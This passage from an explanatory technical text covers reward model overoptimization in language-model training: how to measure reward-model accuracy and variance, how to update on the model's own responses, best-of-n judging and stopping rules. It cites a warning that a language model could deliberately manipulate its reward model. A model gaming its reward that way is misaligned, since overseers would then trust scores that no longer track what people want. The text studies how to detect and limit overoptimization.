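| RewardBench 2 score (Malik and colleagues) | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | 0.87 | Rough signal at low scores only |
| Accuracy on the language model's own responses (Razin and colleagues) | 6 | – | −0.28 |
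| Reward variance (Razin and colleagues) | 6 | – | 0.83 |

Developers can also tune reward models to a benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves, and they see this as a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to the old test. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations, which look for a reward model's shortcomings, predict later performance better than averages do.

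### Training on the language model's own responses

A developer can update a reward model with comparisons of the language model's current responses. Razin and colleagues' experiment with five trained reward models shows that this can have both benefits and drawbacks. The training data contained pairs of the language model's own responses for some prompts and pairs from an existing dataset for the rest.

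| Share of prompts with the language model's own responses | Accuracy on its own responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

Raising the share of the language model's own responses in the data from 0% to 75% improved the reward model's accuracy on those responses by 7 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on the existing dataset by 3. Going from 75% to 100% improved accuracy on the model's own responses by less than half a point and lowered accuracy on the existing dataset by another 10, so a mixture seems sensible. Reward models that were accurate only on the existing dataset tended to cause overoptimization.

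These responses came from the language model before optimization. As the model changes, the developer needs new comparisons. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts β·d·log k more gold reward than a single round would give. Going from one round to four would add as much as going from four to sixteen. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. It also predicts that repeated updates would not reduce the regressional effects they associate with α.

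Each round also needs new labels. Splitting 300,000 comparisons evenly across four rounds would leave 75,000 for each reward model. If gains are proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, this reduces the gain each reward model can support by only about 6%. That may be worthwhile, but Aouad and colleagues derived the formula for comparisons of responses from a fixed starting model.

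Updating helps only if the reward model can represent what people want. Otherwise, updating can converge on the wrong goal, as when the seller with the wrong demand model settled on a price of 8.

### Checks before and during optimization

Before training, the developer can put the candidate reward models on the same scale, sample responses from the language model, and measure the variance of each reward model's scores. Low variance suggests that learning will be slow, but variance doesn't measure whether the scores are right. In one of Razin and colleagues' experiments, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score but not in the true reward.

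The developer should also measure the reward model's accuracy among high-scoring responses, for example by sampling 1,000 responses to each prompt and asking people to compare some of the top ten. About 100 comparisons are enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from chance at two standard errors. Stricter selection can still improve the result when this accuracy is low. With normally distributed errors and an overall accuracy of 75%, it does so even though accuracy within the top 0.1% is only about 58%. The check misses good responses that the reward model underrates, and responses that the language model will produce only after training.

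**Comparing the reward model with an independent judge at increasing levels of optimization shows more directly whether optimization still helps.** For best-of-n, a single pool of N responses to each prompt is enough. Sort them from the lowest to the highest reward-model score, and let g_i be the judge's score for response i. The expected judge's score for best-of-n is then

Σ g_i · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

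where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n responses from N. The fraction is the probability that response i has the highest reward-model score in a random sample of n. With N = 1,000 and n = 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on the top 50 responses, so people can do most of the judging.

Reinforcement learning can reach responses that a sample from the starting model would almost never contain, so the developer needs to repeat the comparison during training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy score rather than against KL divergence.

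Human judges may share the reward model's mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when human approval is the standard for both training and evaluation, failures in the two will be correlated. For example, if people prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, both the reward model and the human judges will favour them. Tests with checkable answers, such as running a program, avoid this problem but cover only some tasks.

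One simple rule is to end training when the judge's average score stops rising and keep the version with the highest score. That version scored highest partly by luck, so the developer should measure it again on new prompts. The rule can fail if the judge's score is too noisy to reveal a small decline, or if the judge and the reward model make the same error. A smooth curve can also mislead. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for language models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

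The result of Aouad and colleagues suggests another rule, which is to let the KL divergence grow with log(pM). For best-of-n, twice as many comparisons can then support about twice as many candidates. But the theory doesn't give a precise limit. Even if every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), the logarithms in their upper and lower bounds for 300,000 comparisons are 13.3 and 6.7 nats, which correspond to about 1.6 million and 2,100 candidates. The developer therefore still needs the judge to find where the true reward peaks.
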